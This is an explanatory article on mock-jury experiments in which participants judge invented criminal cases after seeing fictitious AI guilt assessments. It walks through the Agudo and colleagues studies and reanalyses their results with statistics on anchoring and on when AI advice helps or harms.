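# Mock-jury experiments on AI-assisted guilt judgments

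## What do mock-jury experiments on AI assessments test?

In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch a criminal case and judge it as if they were jurors, but their verdicts don't affect a real defendant. Psychologists and legal scholars have long used such experiments to study what influences verdicts. In a newer version, the volunteers, or mock jurors, also see an AI assessment, which is a conclusion about the defendant that an AI system has supposedly reached, such as "high probability of guilt". Often no such system exists, and the researchers write the conclusions themselves so that they can decide when the AI will be wrong and measure how the error affects the mock jurors.

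In a human-in-the-loop process, a person reviews an automated system's output and confirms or changes it before it takes effect. Laws and policy guidelines on automated decisions treat that person as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this safeguard in two experiments with a fictitious AI that was wrong in a third of the cases.

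Mock-jury experiments on AI assessments test what happens to people's decisions once an AI tool gives them advice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate this question about AI in judicial decisions from two others, which are how well a tool predicts and how it compares with an unaided human. The experiments compare the decisions people reach alone with those they reach after advice. The quality of the tool hardly matters for this purpose, because the effect of advice depends on whether people listen to it, and they may listen even when the tool is imaginary.

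### Why the cases are invented

Judging whether AI advice made a verdict worse requires knowing the right verdict, and in real trials almost nobody knows it. Bornstein and Greene (2011), in *Jury Decision Making*, call this the greatest difficulty in assessing juries. DNA or a late confession settles a few cases. For the rest, researchers can use indirect measures, such as whether the trial judge agrees with the jury. Judges agree roughly 75 to 80 percent of the time, but they are open to the same biases as jurors, so a disagreement does not show who was wrong.

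Researchers also have little access to real juries. The essay *Mock Juries, Real Trials* cites statutes that restrict jury research in the United Kingdom and Canada, and institutional barriers that keep researchers out of the jury room almost everywhere. Even with access, researchers could not run the relevant experiment, because no court would let them give a jury deliberately false advice about a person who may go to prison.

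Invented cases avoid both obstacles. The researchers assemble witness statements and have other people rate beforehand whether each one suggests guilt or innocence. These ratings determine the case's testimony direction, which serves as the answer key. A case is AI-right if the AI assessment agrees with the testimony direction and AI-wrong if it contradicts it. A participant's judgment is accurate if it agrees with the testimony direction.

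This measure is narrower than the word "accuracy" suggests. The case is invented, so there is no fact about whether the man in it climbed the fence. A mock juror who distrusts every witness in the file counts as inaccurate, although nobody could show that she is mistaken. Still, the measure is fairly close to the standard Bornstein and Greene propose for real juries, which is whether a verdict was reasonable in light of the evidence and the law.

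Mock-jury experiments differ from real trials in several ways. Most mock jurors never see a courtroom. Many read a short written summary alone, and they know that nobody will be punished whatever they answer. The format can also affect the result. *Intimate partner rape*, a study of mock jurors, cites research in which participants blamed the victim less after watching a video of the case than after reading about it. The frequent use of students seems to be a smaller problem, since *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites work that found negligible differences between student and community samples.

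In most of these experiments, participants answer separately and never deliberate. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a systematic review of one branch of the field, included no study that required deliberation. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, Willmott and Woodhams (2025) showed 13 twelve-person juries a 24-minute filmed reconstruction of a genuine rape trial and recorded each person's verdict before and after discussion. Only 19 of the 156 participants (12.2 percent) changed their verdicts, 16 of them from guilty to not guilty. Individual judgments are therefore a decent guide to people's verdicts after discussion, though discussion seems to move more people toward acquittal than toward conviction. None of these juries saw an AI assessment, so the study doesn't show whether discussion would make a group more or less likely to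 accept an AI's error.

Giving an invented case a clear right answer also makes it less realistic. Bornstein and Greene observe that the cases that reach a jury are close ones, because the parties drop, settle or plea-bargain the others. The clearer researchers make the right answer, the more one-sided the invented case has to be.

A shadow jury falls between a mock jury and a real one. Its members sit through a real trial and deliberate, but their verdict has no legal effect. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* describes Oxford research from the 1970s that used shadow juries in thirty trials, and later examples in Illinois and Korea. In principle, a researcher could give a shadow jury wrong AI advice without harming the defendant. But because the case would be real, the researcher would again not know for certain whether the defendant was guilty.

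### Guilt is not risk

A guilt assessment concerns whether the defendant committed the act. For example, an AI system might read the witness statements about a break-in and report a high probability that the accused was the intruder. A risk assessment predicts future conduct. RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use, estimates how likely an inmate is to reoffend. A person may be plainly guilty but very unlikely to offend again, or innocent of the charge but rated a high risk.

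Bail recommendations and guilt assessments also draw on different information. A system that recommends bail decisions typically uses prior convictions and missed court dates, according to *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025), and treats the defendant as one of a group of people with similar records. A system that assesses guilt would have to weigh the evidence about a particular event.

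A more basic difference is that predictions of risk are easier to check than judgments of guilt. A released defendant either appears in court or does not, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk assessment partly because such outcomes give comparatively clear benchmarks. The benchmarks are still incomplete, because nobody can observe what a person kept in jail would have done if released. They cite a systematic review of six American pretrial tools that reports scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A tool that scored guilt usually could not be tested this way, because no later event settles whether it was right.

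Courts and prisons use risk tools, of which COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment are the best-known American examples. AI that gives a court a probability of guilt is still mainly experimental, as far as public reporting in late 2026 shows, but the gap between experiment and practice is narrowing. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's judicial department launched the first phase of an AI platform for prosecutors and criminal courts. According to Al-Ittihad's *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026), its "judicial assistant" analyses certain types of cases, recommends decisions and drafts judgments, but a human makes the final decision and is not bound by the recommendation. Recommending a judgment in a criminal case must come close to giving a view on guilt, even without a stated probability. Courts in Shenzhen, China, have used an AI system to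 assist with trials since June 2024. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reports that it has been used in more than 600,000 cases, under the rule that only judges bear judicial responsibility.

Researchers have already built programs that predict guilt outright, and these tend to err toward guilty verdicts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested such programs on about 3,400 real South Korean judgments. An earlier system classed 82.93 percent of the innocent defendants as guilty, which Jeong and Lee attribute to training texts that describe the facts from the prosecution's side. When they had a language model play the judge and then argue against itself as defence lawyer, the rate fell to 16.69 percent. In a separate comparison, however, adding the lawyer raised the share of guilty defendants whom the model acquitted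 from 3.93 to 33.93 percent.

Mock-jury experiments measure how an AI's opinion about guilt affects the people who read it. Jeong and Lee measured the model's own mistakes, as do researchers who have language models play the jurors. Neither kind of study shows the effect on people, because no human judges anything in them. Mock-jury experiments test assessments of guilt even when their design imitates a risk tool. Agudo and colleagues, for example, copied the workflow of RisCanvi but had their fictitious AI assess whether defendants were guilty.

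### Rejecting the AI and moving towards it anyway

Compliance means giving the same answer as the AI assessment, either by confirming it or by choosing the same level independently. Compliance does no harm when the AI is right. Automation bias is excessive compliance with an automated system that is wrong, and researchers have documented it in aviation, medicine and process control. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment on drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 percent when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for the patient.

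Anchoring is a different mechanism, in which people start an estimate from a value they have seen and adjust too little away from it. It can affect people even when they don't intend to follow the AI's assessment.

In an invented case, the police charge a man with trespassing in a warehouse, but five witnesses either place him across town or describe someone much taller. A mock juror, Marta, reads their statements. On her own, she would give a guilt rating (a judgment of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100) of 20. Before she answers, the screen shows the AI assessment, "high probability of guilt". Marta thinks this is wrong and uses a button to change it to "low". She then enters her own guilt rating, 35.

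Marta did not comply under the definition of compliance, but the AI still moved her judgment by 15 points. A researcher who counted only confirmed assessments would record no influence. If she had selected "medium" instead of "low", she would still have rejected the AI's answer, but she would also have missed the answer the testimony supported.

Marta's 15-point shift may not be a mistake. Suppose she knew that the AI is right two times out of three, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, and that it had evidence she had not seen. Its verdict of "guilty" should then double her odds of guilt. Her initial rating of 20 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, which double to 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33 percent. That is close to her final rating of 35. The shift is hard to defend only if the AI had no evidence beyond the same five statements, or if she had no grounds for trusting it. A change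 in ratings therefore shows that the AI had influence, but calling that influence a bias requires a further argument.

### Three statistical terms

Experimenters can observe the 35 Marta gave, but not the 20 she would have given otherwise. They therefore compare groups, randomly assigning participants to judge with or without first seeing the AI assessment. With enough participants, the groups will be similar on average in everything else, from age to suspicion of witnesses, so a difference in ratings too large to be explained by chance suggests that the AI assessment affected them.

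An interaction effect is present when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a wrong AI might raise the average guilt rating from 20 to 35 when the testimony points to innocence, and lower it from 80 to 65 when the testimony points to guilt. The average across both kinds of case would be 50 with or without the AI, so the AI would appear to have no effect. The interaction would be 30 points, the difference between a rise of 15 and a fall of 15.

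An effect size expresses how large a difference is, as opposed to how sure one can be that it exists. Cohen's *d* does this by dividing the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers scatter around their average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

A gap of 15 points gives a *d* of 0.75 if the standard deviation is 20, and 0.5 if it is 30. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. However, a small shift can change the verdict in a close case, while a large one may not be enough to change it in a clear case.

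## How was the central experiment built, and what did its first version find?

In practice, the AI system usually gives its assessment first, so the official who reviews it never has to form a view from scratch. Agudo and colleagues suspected that the AI's assessment then works as an anchor. They tested this in two experiments, each comparing an AI-first group, which saw the assessment before judging the case, with a judgment-first group, which judged the case and saw the assessment afterwards.

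### The case files

The cases came from ForenPsy 1.0, a bank of invented witness statements that psychologists at the University of Deusto in Bilbao wrote in Spanish for this kind of research. It contains three cases with 15 statements each. In the homicide case, M.L.P. is on trial for stabbing A.R.V. to death in the street between ten and eleven at night, and the victim's wallet and gold chain are missing. In the threats case, M.A.Z. is suspected of sending N.M.D. an email with a death threat and a demand for 3,000 euros, which investigators traced to a video-game café. In the trespassing case, J.S.S. is suspected of forcing the back door of a clothes shop with a crowbar outside opening hours. The intruder took nothing.

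Álvarez Lafuente (2025), in *Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, prints all 45 statements and explains how the researchers tested them. They chose offences that a lay jury can try in Spain and used initials instead of names to avoid hinting at anyone's gender, nationality or class. Sixty people then read the statements on paper, marked whether each one pointed to innocence or guilt, and rated its importance to their verdict from 1 to 5. On average, 81 percent of them chose the intended direction, based on the figures for the individual statements (the thesis's text gives 83).

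Individual statements varied a lot around that average. One witness remembers seeing M.L.P. in a bar at the time of the killing because a football match was on, and all but one of the 60 raters took this as a sign of innocence. The raters split evenly on whether the victim's gambling debts suggested guilt or innocence. A slight majority thought that J.S.S.'s repeated visits to the shop that week suggested guilt, although the statement was meant to suggest innocence.

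Raters could also agree on which way a piece of evidence pointed without considering it strong. Every rater thought J.S.S.'s clean record pointed to innocence, but they gave it an average importance of only 2.43 out of 5. The bar alibi scored 4.00, the highest in the bank. The evidence in a file can therefore all point one way and still be inconclusive, which matters later for what counts as a wrong answer.

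In Experiment 1, participants saw seven statements about each case, either all pointing to guilt or all pointing to innocence. The direction was chosen at random. Agudo and colleagues made five of the statements clear and two somewhat ambiguous because they thought this would make the cases more realistic.

The experiment's own materials, available on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, are a better starting point for a rerun than the printed bank. Álvarez Lafuente lists only six innocence statements for the homicide, one fewer than the experiment needs. The trespassing case has exactly seven guilt statements, so its guilt version would have to use all of them, including two that only just over half of the raters read as incriminating. A newer bank by Álvarez, Martínez and colleagues (2025), published in *ForenPsy*, has seven guilt and seven innocence statements for each of nine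 cases. Three legal experts reviewed the new statements, and 300 people rated them.

### What a participant did

Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 people in Spain through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Only 12 reported work or studies related to justice. The researchers asked participants to assess how likely several defendants were to be guilty, based on witness testimony and with support from an AI system. Participants first rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, then judged three cases in random order.

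The fictitious AI gave one of two assessments, "high probability of guilt" or "low probability of guilt". Its assessment agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third, which made it right 66 percent of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants this figure because officials who use such tools usually don't know their accuracy either.

Suppose a participant in the AI-first group reaches her last case, and it is the homicide with the innocence statements. She goes through three steps:

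1. She reads the description of the case and the seven statements.
2. She sees the AI assessment, "high probability of guilt", above two buttons, Confirm and Modify. If she clicks Confirm, she moves on. If she clicks Modify, a list opens below the buttons and she chooses a high, medium or low probability of guilt.
3. The AI assessment disappears. She gives her own judgment by choosing high, medium or low from the same kind of list, and the screen tells her that this answer closes the case for good.

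In the judgment-first group, the second and third steps are swapped. A participant reads the file, gives her own judgment, then sees the AI assessment and confirms or modifies her judgment. That response ends her work on the case.

Agudo and colleagues included the third step so that everyone would give at least one judgment of their own, including those who simply clicked Confirm, and so that both groups would answer equally often. The step may seem redundant for someone who has just chosen "low" from an identical list, but it also provides the central comparison. Both groups answer the same question about the same kind of file, on the same scale and with no AI assessment in view, but only the AI-first group has already seen the assessment of that case.

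The middle option, "medium," let the researchers distinguish people who followed the witnesses from those who rejected the AI's answer without following the witnesses. They therefore scored "medium" as inaccurate.

The buttons and the three levels imitate RisCanvi. Agudo and colleagues asked about guilt rather than reoffending because they expected laypeople to find judging a past act easier than predicting a future one.

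### How accurate were people's own judgments?

In the AI-wrong case, 49 of the 74 people in the judgment-first group judged accurately (66.2 percent), compared with only 28 of 76 in the AI-first group (36.8 percent). Agudo and colleagues checked the difference with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ. If they did not, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (χ² = 12.95, p < 0.001). The size of the difference is less certain, as the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 14 to 45 percentage points. This interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

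The result was the opposite in the AI-right cases, where 48 of the 76 people in the AI-first group were accurate (63.2 percent), compared with 26 of the 74 in the judgment-first group (35.1 percent). This difference was also statistically significant (χ² = 11.8, p < 0.001).

The two pairs of percentages look like mirror images, but they measure different things. Each participant had two AI-right cases, and Agudo and colleagues counted a person as accurate only if she got both of them right. That is a harder test than getting a single case right. If a person's two answers are independent, and she has the same chance *p* of being right in each, then her chance of getting both right is *p* squared. For the judgment-first group this gives

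$$p^2 = 0.351, \qquad p = \sqrt{0.351} \approx 0.59$$

and for the AI-first group

$$p = \sqrt{0.632} \approx 0.79$$

So the rates per case are roughly 59 and 79 percent. The conversion also makes more sense of the judgment-first group's results. Its members had not yet seen the AI's assessment of the case, so they should have done about equally well whether that assessment was going to be right or wrong. Their converted rates of 59 and 66 percent fit that expectation. Without the conversion, they would seem almost twice as good at the cases that the AI later got wrong.

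This assumes that each person's two answers are independent, but cautious people may choose "medium" every time. The answers would then be correlated, and the true rates per case would be lower. If everyone got either both cases right or neither, the rates would be the original 35 and 63 percent. Counting the individual answers in the public data would give the true rates.

Taking the estimates at face value, seeing a correct AI assessment first raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points per case, and seeing a wrong one first lowered it by about 29. But the AI was right in two cases for every one it got wrong. Over all three cases, the AI-first group would average about 1.96 accurate judgments and the judgment-first group about 1.85, so the AI-first group was no less accurate overall.

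On average, people in the AI-first group did no better than the fictitious AI alone, which would have scored 2 out of 3. In the one case it got wrong, a bit more than a third of them gave the answer the witnesses supported. They also departed from its two correct assessments about a fifth of the time, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

### What the first experiment could not separate

The AI-wrong case always came last. By then participants had seen two assessments that fitted the testimony, so as far as they could tell, the AI had made no mistakes. The 66 percent figure covers all three cases, including the one they had yet to judge. Experiment 1 therefore measured how people respond to the first error of a system that has looked reliable, and it can't show whether they would trust the system less afterwards.

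The two groups can still be compared with each other, since both saw the error at the same point. But its fixed position weakens any comparison between the harm of a wrong assessment and the benefit of a right one, because people may have been more tired or more practised by the third case.

A more basic gap is that no group worked without an AI throughout. The judgment-first group is a decent but imperfect substitute for measuring people's own judgments. Before the last case, its members had seen two AI assessments and knew a third was coming. Since the AI only ever answered "high" or "low", they may have learned to avoid "medium", which would have made them look more accurate. They may also have taken less care because they expected a second opinion. The missing group is a bigger problem for the confirm-or-modify step, where everyone had the AI assessment on the screen, so there is no unaided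 answer to compare with.

The AI-first group also read the AI's assessment and clicked to confirm or modify it just before judging, and some probably repeated that answer to be consistent. The 29-point gap therefore reflects the whole procedure, and may overstate the effect of only seeing the assessment.

In the last case, an answer of "medium" counted as inaccurate. A third of the judgment-first group missed the right answer, even though every statement pointed the same way and they had not yet seen the AI's assessment. Few of them are likely to have read seven signs of innocence and concluded that guilt was highly probable, so most of the misses were presumably "medium". Agudo and colleagues do not report how the misses divided between "medium" and the opposite extreme.

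If so, much of the fall from 66 to 37 percent may consist of people who moved from a firm answer to an unsure one rather than to the AI's wrong verdict. That would fit with how few participants adopted the wrong assessment when they could confirm or modify it. The result would also look less like blind obedience, since a juror who never cross-examined the witnesses might well hesitate when the AI disagrees. As with Marta's shift, though, the hesitation is hard to defend if the AI had no further evidence, and participants were given no reason to think it had.

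### What Experiment 2 changed

Agudo and colleagues designed the second experiment mainly to get a finer measurement from more people and more cases.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 150, from Spain | 260 native Spanish speakers, from any country |
| AI-first / judgment-first | 76 / 74 | 132 / 128 |
| Cases per person | 3 | 9 |
| AI-wrong cases | 1, always last | 3, never first |
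| Statements per case | 7, of which 2 ambiguous | 5, all clear |
| Own judgment | high, medium or low | 0 to 100 |
| Preregistered | no | yes |

The largest national groups were Mexicans (40 percent), Spaniards (37.7 percent) and Chileans (8.5 percent). The AI was still right in two thirds of the cases, and it was wrong once in each type of crime. The cases appeared in random order, except that the AI was always right in the first one so that participants would gain some confidence in it. This removes the concern about an error that always comes last, although participants still began with a good impression of the AI.

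Three of the nine cases came from ForenPsy 1.0. The researchers drafted the other six with ChatGPT and edited them. They then had 52 volunteers rate the new statements and kept those that pointed most clearly to innocence or guilt. All 52 worked for the same Spanish technology consultancy, which is a narrow group to rely on for setting the correct answers, but this probably made little difference because the statements were so one-sided.

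Agudo and colleagues deliberately dropped the ambiguous statements so that the verdict would be obvious. If a wrong AI assessment still misled people, they reasoned, it would be misleading them in cases they could easily have solved alone. The change also makes the files resemble real trials even less.

The new 0–100 scale applied only to people's own judgments. The AI assessment remained "high" or "low", and the Modify button still opened a list of three levels. With the new scale, a participant who becomes less sure of a defendant's innocence can move from 10 to 30, and the researchers can record the shift without deciding which ratings count as wrong.

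They also preregistered the experiment, meaning they publicly recorded their plan in advance. This limits their freedom to choose whichever scoring method looks best once the results are in. Experiment 1 was not preregistered. Preregistration would have settled in advance choices like the rule that people had to get both AI-right cases correct.

In Experiment 2, the researchers no longer asked participants about their confidence in themselves and in the AI, because these measures had not affected the results of Experiment 1. This was not a very good reason. According to a footnote in the same article, too few people in Experiment 1 had followed the wrong assessment to test whether confidence made them more likely to do so. Without the confidence measures, Experiment 2 could not test this either.

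The direction of the testimony varied at random from case to case and was not balanced within each person. Some participants therefore had three AI-wrong cases that all pointed to innocence, or three that all pointed to guilt. The main analysis compared each person's ratings in the two directions, so it could use only people who had seen both. Its degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people included, imply that it used 190 of the 260 participants. The footnote on this point gives counts of 117 and 111 "trials" for the AI-first group, but 132 people with three AI-wrong cases each make 396 trials, so these must be counts of people.

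Experiment 2 also had no group that worked without an AI, and it still measured accuracy only against the direction of the testimony. Wrong AI assessments again moved people's own judgments away from the testimony, but the benefit of correct ones was no longer statistically detectable.

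## Does it matter whether the testimony points to guilt or to innocence?

In Experiment 2, a wrong AI assessment shifted people's guilt ratings by about the same amount in either direction. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's "high probability of guilt" gave guilt ratings about 10 points higher than people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, people who had seen "low probability of guilt" gave ratings 9 points lower. The table shows the averages that Agudo and colleagues report, with standard deviations in brackets. A negative *d* means the judgment-first group gave the lower rating.

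| Case | Testimony | AI assessment | Judgment-first | AI-first | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong | innocence | high | 18.1 (15.2) | 28.2 (22.5) | −0.53 | 0.007 |
| AI-wrong | guilt | low | 79.8 (15.7) | 70.8 (21.0) | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| AI-right | innocence | low | 18.9 (12.8) | 16.9 (11.5) | 0.16 | 0.575 |
| AI-right | guilt | high | 77.8 (16.1) | 81.3 (13.8) | −0.23 | 0.139 |

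As expected, the judgment-first group's ratings were about the same in the AI-wrong and AI-right cases: 18.1 and 18.9 for innocence testimony, and 79.8 and 77.8 for guilt testimony. So the AI-wrong cases were no harder than the others, and the AI caused the gaps between the groups in those cases.

The testimony still affected ratings far more than the AI did. Without the AI's assessment, people rated the apparently guilty about 62 points above the apparently innocent. After a wrong assessment, the gap was still 43 points, and the average rating stayed on the side of the scale that the testimony supported.

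### Why the two groups look the same on average

When the AI was wrong, the average rating across both kinds of testimony was 49.0 in the judgment-first group and 49.5 in the AI-first group (*p* = 0.747). The averages were similar because ratings rose for the apparently innocent and fell for the apparently guilty, and these changes cancelled out.

The influence shows up in the interaction, which here is the difference between two gaps:

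$$(79.8 - 18.1) - (70.8 - 28.2) = 61.7 - 42.6 = 19.1$$

Agudo and colleagues tested for an interaction between testimony and group using an analysis of variance. This method divides the variation in ratings into parts associated with the testimony, the group, and their interaction, plus a remainder. The statistic *F* compares one of these parts with the remainder. For the interaction, *F* was 16.3, with 1 and 188 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand times.

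The matching measure of size is partial eta squared, which is the interaction's share of the variation once the other two effects are out of the way. It follows directly from *F*:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{16.3 \times 1}{16.3 \times 1 + 188} \approx 0.080$$

So the interaction accounts for about 8 percent of that variation. The figure for the testimony itself is 77 percent.

The effects cancelled out because the direction of the testimony was random, so about half of the AI's errors accused someone who looked innocent and about half cleared someone who looked guilty. Real systems may err more in one direction. The older verdict-prediction program that Jeong and Lee tested classed most innocent defendants as guilty. If people moved towards its answers as they did here, its mistakes would raise guilt ratings overall.

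### Equal in points, unequal in law

The two shifts, 10.1 and 9.0 points, are too close to tell apart, since each is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and the high standard of proof in criminal trials reflects the same priority. A wrong "high" moves a mock juror towards the worse error, but the participants showed no sign of guarding against it more than against the opposite one.

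Another experiment seems to have found that people resist an AI's accusations more than its judgments that someone is telling the truth. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short personal statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true. A slider beside each statement showed a fictitious AI's judgment, and participants gave their own on a second slider. When the AI classed a statement as a lie, participants' answers were on average 19.4 points (out of 100) closer to truth than the AI's. When it classed a statement as true, their answers were on average only 5.3 points closer to deception.

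That result does not necessarily show a strong reluctance to accuse. Agudo and colleagues compared people who had seen the AI's assessment with people who had not, whereas Loconte and colleagues measured how far people's answers ended up from the AI's and had no group that judged without it. The AI's ratings averaged about 25 for supposed lies and 75 for supposed truths, with 100 standing for certain truth. The participants' own answers must therefore have averaged roughly 45 and 70, which are equally far from about 57. People who lean slightly towards believing others would produce the same figures if the AI moved them by the same amount in both directions. Loconte and colleagues cite a theory that people believe others by default.

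The mock jurors in Experiment 2 showed no such reluctance to convict. Without AI assistance, their ratings for testimony pointing to guilt were about as far from the guilty end of the scale as their ratings for testimony pointing to innocence were from the innocent end. This may be because the statements were so one-sided. If so, jurors might be more hesitant to convict when a file is ambiguous.

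### Does correct advice barely help?

Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct AI support is "not as beneficial as it may seem", while incorrect support is harmful. When the AI was right, they found no significant difference between the groups for either kind of testimony, and they write that the benefit found in Experiment 1 seems to disappear with a finer scale and more cases.

Their analysis supports this less strongly than it first appears to. The interaction was significant in cases where the AI was right (*F* = 5.28, *p* = 0.022). People who had seen a correct assessment rated the two kinds of defendant 64.4 points apart, compared with 58.9 points for those who had not. So a correct AI assessment moved people slightly further in the direction of the witnesses.

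The pairwise comparisons did not detect this because they split the evidence in two and then tested each half against a stricter threshold. Four averages make six possible pairs, and testing more pairs makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. Agudo and colleagues therefore applied a Tukey correction, which requires stronger evidence for all six. But four of those pairs compare guilt testimony with innocence testimony, where nobody doubted there would be a difference. Without the correction, the comparison for guilt testimony would have had a *p* of about 0.03. A small benefit probably exists.

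Whether it outweighs the harm depends on how often the AI is right. Agudo and colleagues do not calculate this, but their averages allow it. A correct assessment moved ratings towards the testimony by 2.0 and 3.5 points, or 2.75 on average. A wrong one moved them away by 10.1 and 9.0, or 9.55 on average. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, gains and losses balance when

$$p \times 2.75 = (1-p) \times 9.55, \qquad p = \frac{9.55}{2.75 + 9.55} \approx 0.78$$

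On these figures, seeing an AI's assessment first does more good than harm only if the AI is right in more than about 78 percent of cases. The fictitious AI was right in two thirds of cases, giving a net loss of about 1.35 points per case. That loss is probably too small to distinguish from zero with this much data, which is consistent with Experiment 1, where the AI-first group was no less accurate overall.

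The 78 percent break-even point is uncertain because the *F* value implies that the average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.1 points. Even with the loss held fixed at 9.55, the break-even point ranges from 65 to 96 percent.

A larger problem is that the calculation depends on how easy the cases were. People who judged alone were already within about 20 points of the correct end of the scale, so a correct AI could improve their ratings by only about 20 points, while a wrong one could worsen them by about 80. A better measure is the share of the available distance that people moved. With a wrong AI, they moved 12 percent of the way towards its end of the scale for innocence testimony and 11 percent for guilt testimony. With a correct AI, the shares were 11 and 16 percent. By this measure, people gave the AI about the same weight whether it was right or wrong, and wrong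 advice changed their ratings more because it was further from their own judgment.

A much larger data set on AI advice shows a similar imbalance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process", here the source of the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. Participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. When the AI confirmed a probability of 90 percent or more, people moved by less than one point on average. When it contradicted a probability of 10 percent or less, their average answer rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. When it contradicted an answer close to 50 percent, they moved by about 8 points.

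So correct advice does little for people who are already fairly sure of the right answer, as most participants in Experiment 2 were. In a case that leaves mock jurors near 50, right and wrong assessments would have similar room to move their judgments, and the break-even point should be closer to 50 percent than to 78. Agudo and colleagues deliberately removed such cases, so their finding about correct advice should not be applied to close cases, where a court would most want help.

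The small gains also may not be real improvements. Accuracy here means closeness to the end of the scale that the testimony supports, but five witness statements don't make innocence certain, so a guilt rating of 17 isn't clearly better than one of 19.

The break-even point changes again if the two errors have different weights. In the spirit of Blackstone's ratio, each point of movement could count ten times as much when the defendant looks innocent. An assessment of "high" helps by 3.5 points when it is right and harms by 10.1 when it is wrong, so with the harm counted tenfold, it would have to be right about 97 percent of the time to break even. For "low", the benefit is counted tenfold instead, and being right 31 percent of the time would be enough. Multiplying rating points by ten is a crude way to value a wrongful conviction, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain under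 quite different weights. This favours tools that only warn of possible innocence over tools that report both guilt and innocence. Jeong and Lee propose a similar use for their own system, which they present as an aid for spotting innocence that legal professionals have overlooked.

### Could it be rational to move towards the AI?

All of this assumes that a judgment gets worse when it moves away from the testimony. But the objection raised by Marta's shift from 20 to 35 applies here too. If the AI's opinion is evidence, ignoring it would be a mistake.

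Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weight would be reasonable. In its odds form it is

$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(I \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid I)}$$

where *G* is guilt, *I* is innocence and *R* is the AI's report. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, expresses how much more probable the report is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. For an AI that is right two times in three, as in Marta's example, the ratio is 2 when it reports "high" and one half when it reports "low". A guilt rating of 18.1 then rises to about 31, and one of 79.8 falls to about 66.

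People who saw a wrong assessment gave average ratings of 28.2 and 70.8. By this standard they adjusted their ratings too little, and the "damage" in the cases where the AI was wrong is what happens when reasonable people hear from a source that is usually right but is mistaken this time.

This account fits the cases where the AI was right much less well. The next table compares the actual ratings with two predictions, both starting from the judgment-first averages. One treats the AI as an independent source that is right two times in three. The other assumes that people move 12 percent of the way to the AI's end of the scale.

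| Case and testimony | Judgment-first | Bayes' rule | 12 percent of the way | Actual AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong, innocence | 18.1 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| AI-wrong, guilt | 79.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| AI-right, innocence | 18.9 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| AI-right, guilt | 77.8 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

If people had applied Bayes' rule to an independent AI's assessments, correct ones would have moved them by 8 to 10 points, nearly as much as wrong ones. Correct assessments actually moved them by 2 to 3.5 points. People acted as if the AI was right about 63 percent of the time when it contradicted the witnesses, but only 54 percent of the time when it agreed with them. Assuming that people moved a fixed 12 percent of the way toward the AI's assessment gives results within a point of all four averages, but this fit is less impressive than it looks because 12 percent was chosen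 to match them. The averages don't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved all the way.

In the face experiment, a model based on Bayes' rule also did worst on the pooled data, even with extra parameters for common errors such as underrating the advice. Kovach and colleagues estimate that it captured 42 percent of the predictable variation in people's revisions, while a model in which people move a fixed share of the way towards a target captured 91 percent.

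Mock jurors may still be reasoning carefully when they revise their ratings a little after the AI agrees with them and more after it disagrees. Suppose a juror assumes that the AI was given the same statements as she was, and perhaps something more. She will expect it to agree with her, so she learns little when it does. When it disagrees, she may reasonably suspect that its judgment reflects something she hasn't seen. Kovach and colleagues make the general point that, with no restriction on what people may believe about the link between the AI's report and their own information, Bayes' rule can justify any revision of a belief that falls short of certainty. Ratings alone therefore can't prove that the participants reasoned badly.

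### What an AI adds if it has read the same file

The best reply to the objection is that the 31 and 66 assume an independent source. Let *X* be the five statements that the mock juror has already read. The likelihood ratio that matters to her is then

$$\frac{P(R \mid G, X)}{P(R \mid I, X)}$$

If the AI's report depends only on *X*, plus perhaps some random error, then once *X* is fixed the report is equally probable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The ratio is then 1, and she should not change her rating, because that would count the same witnesses twice.

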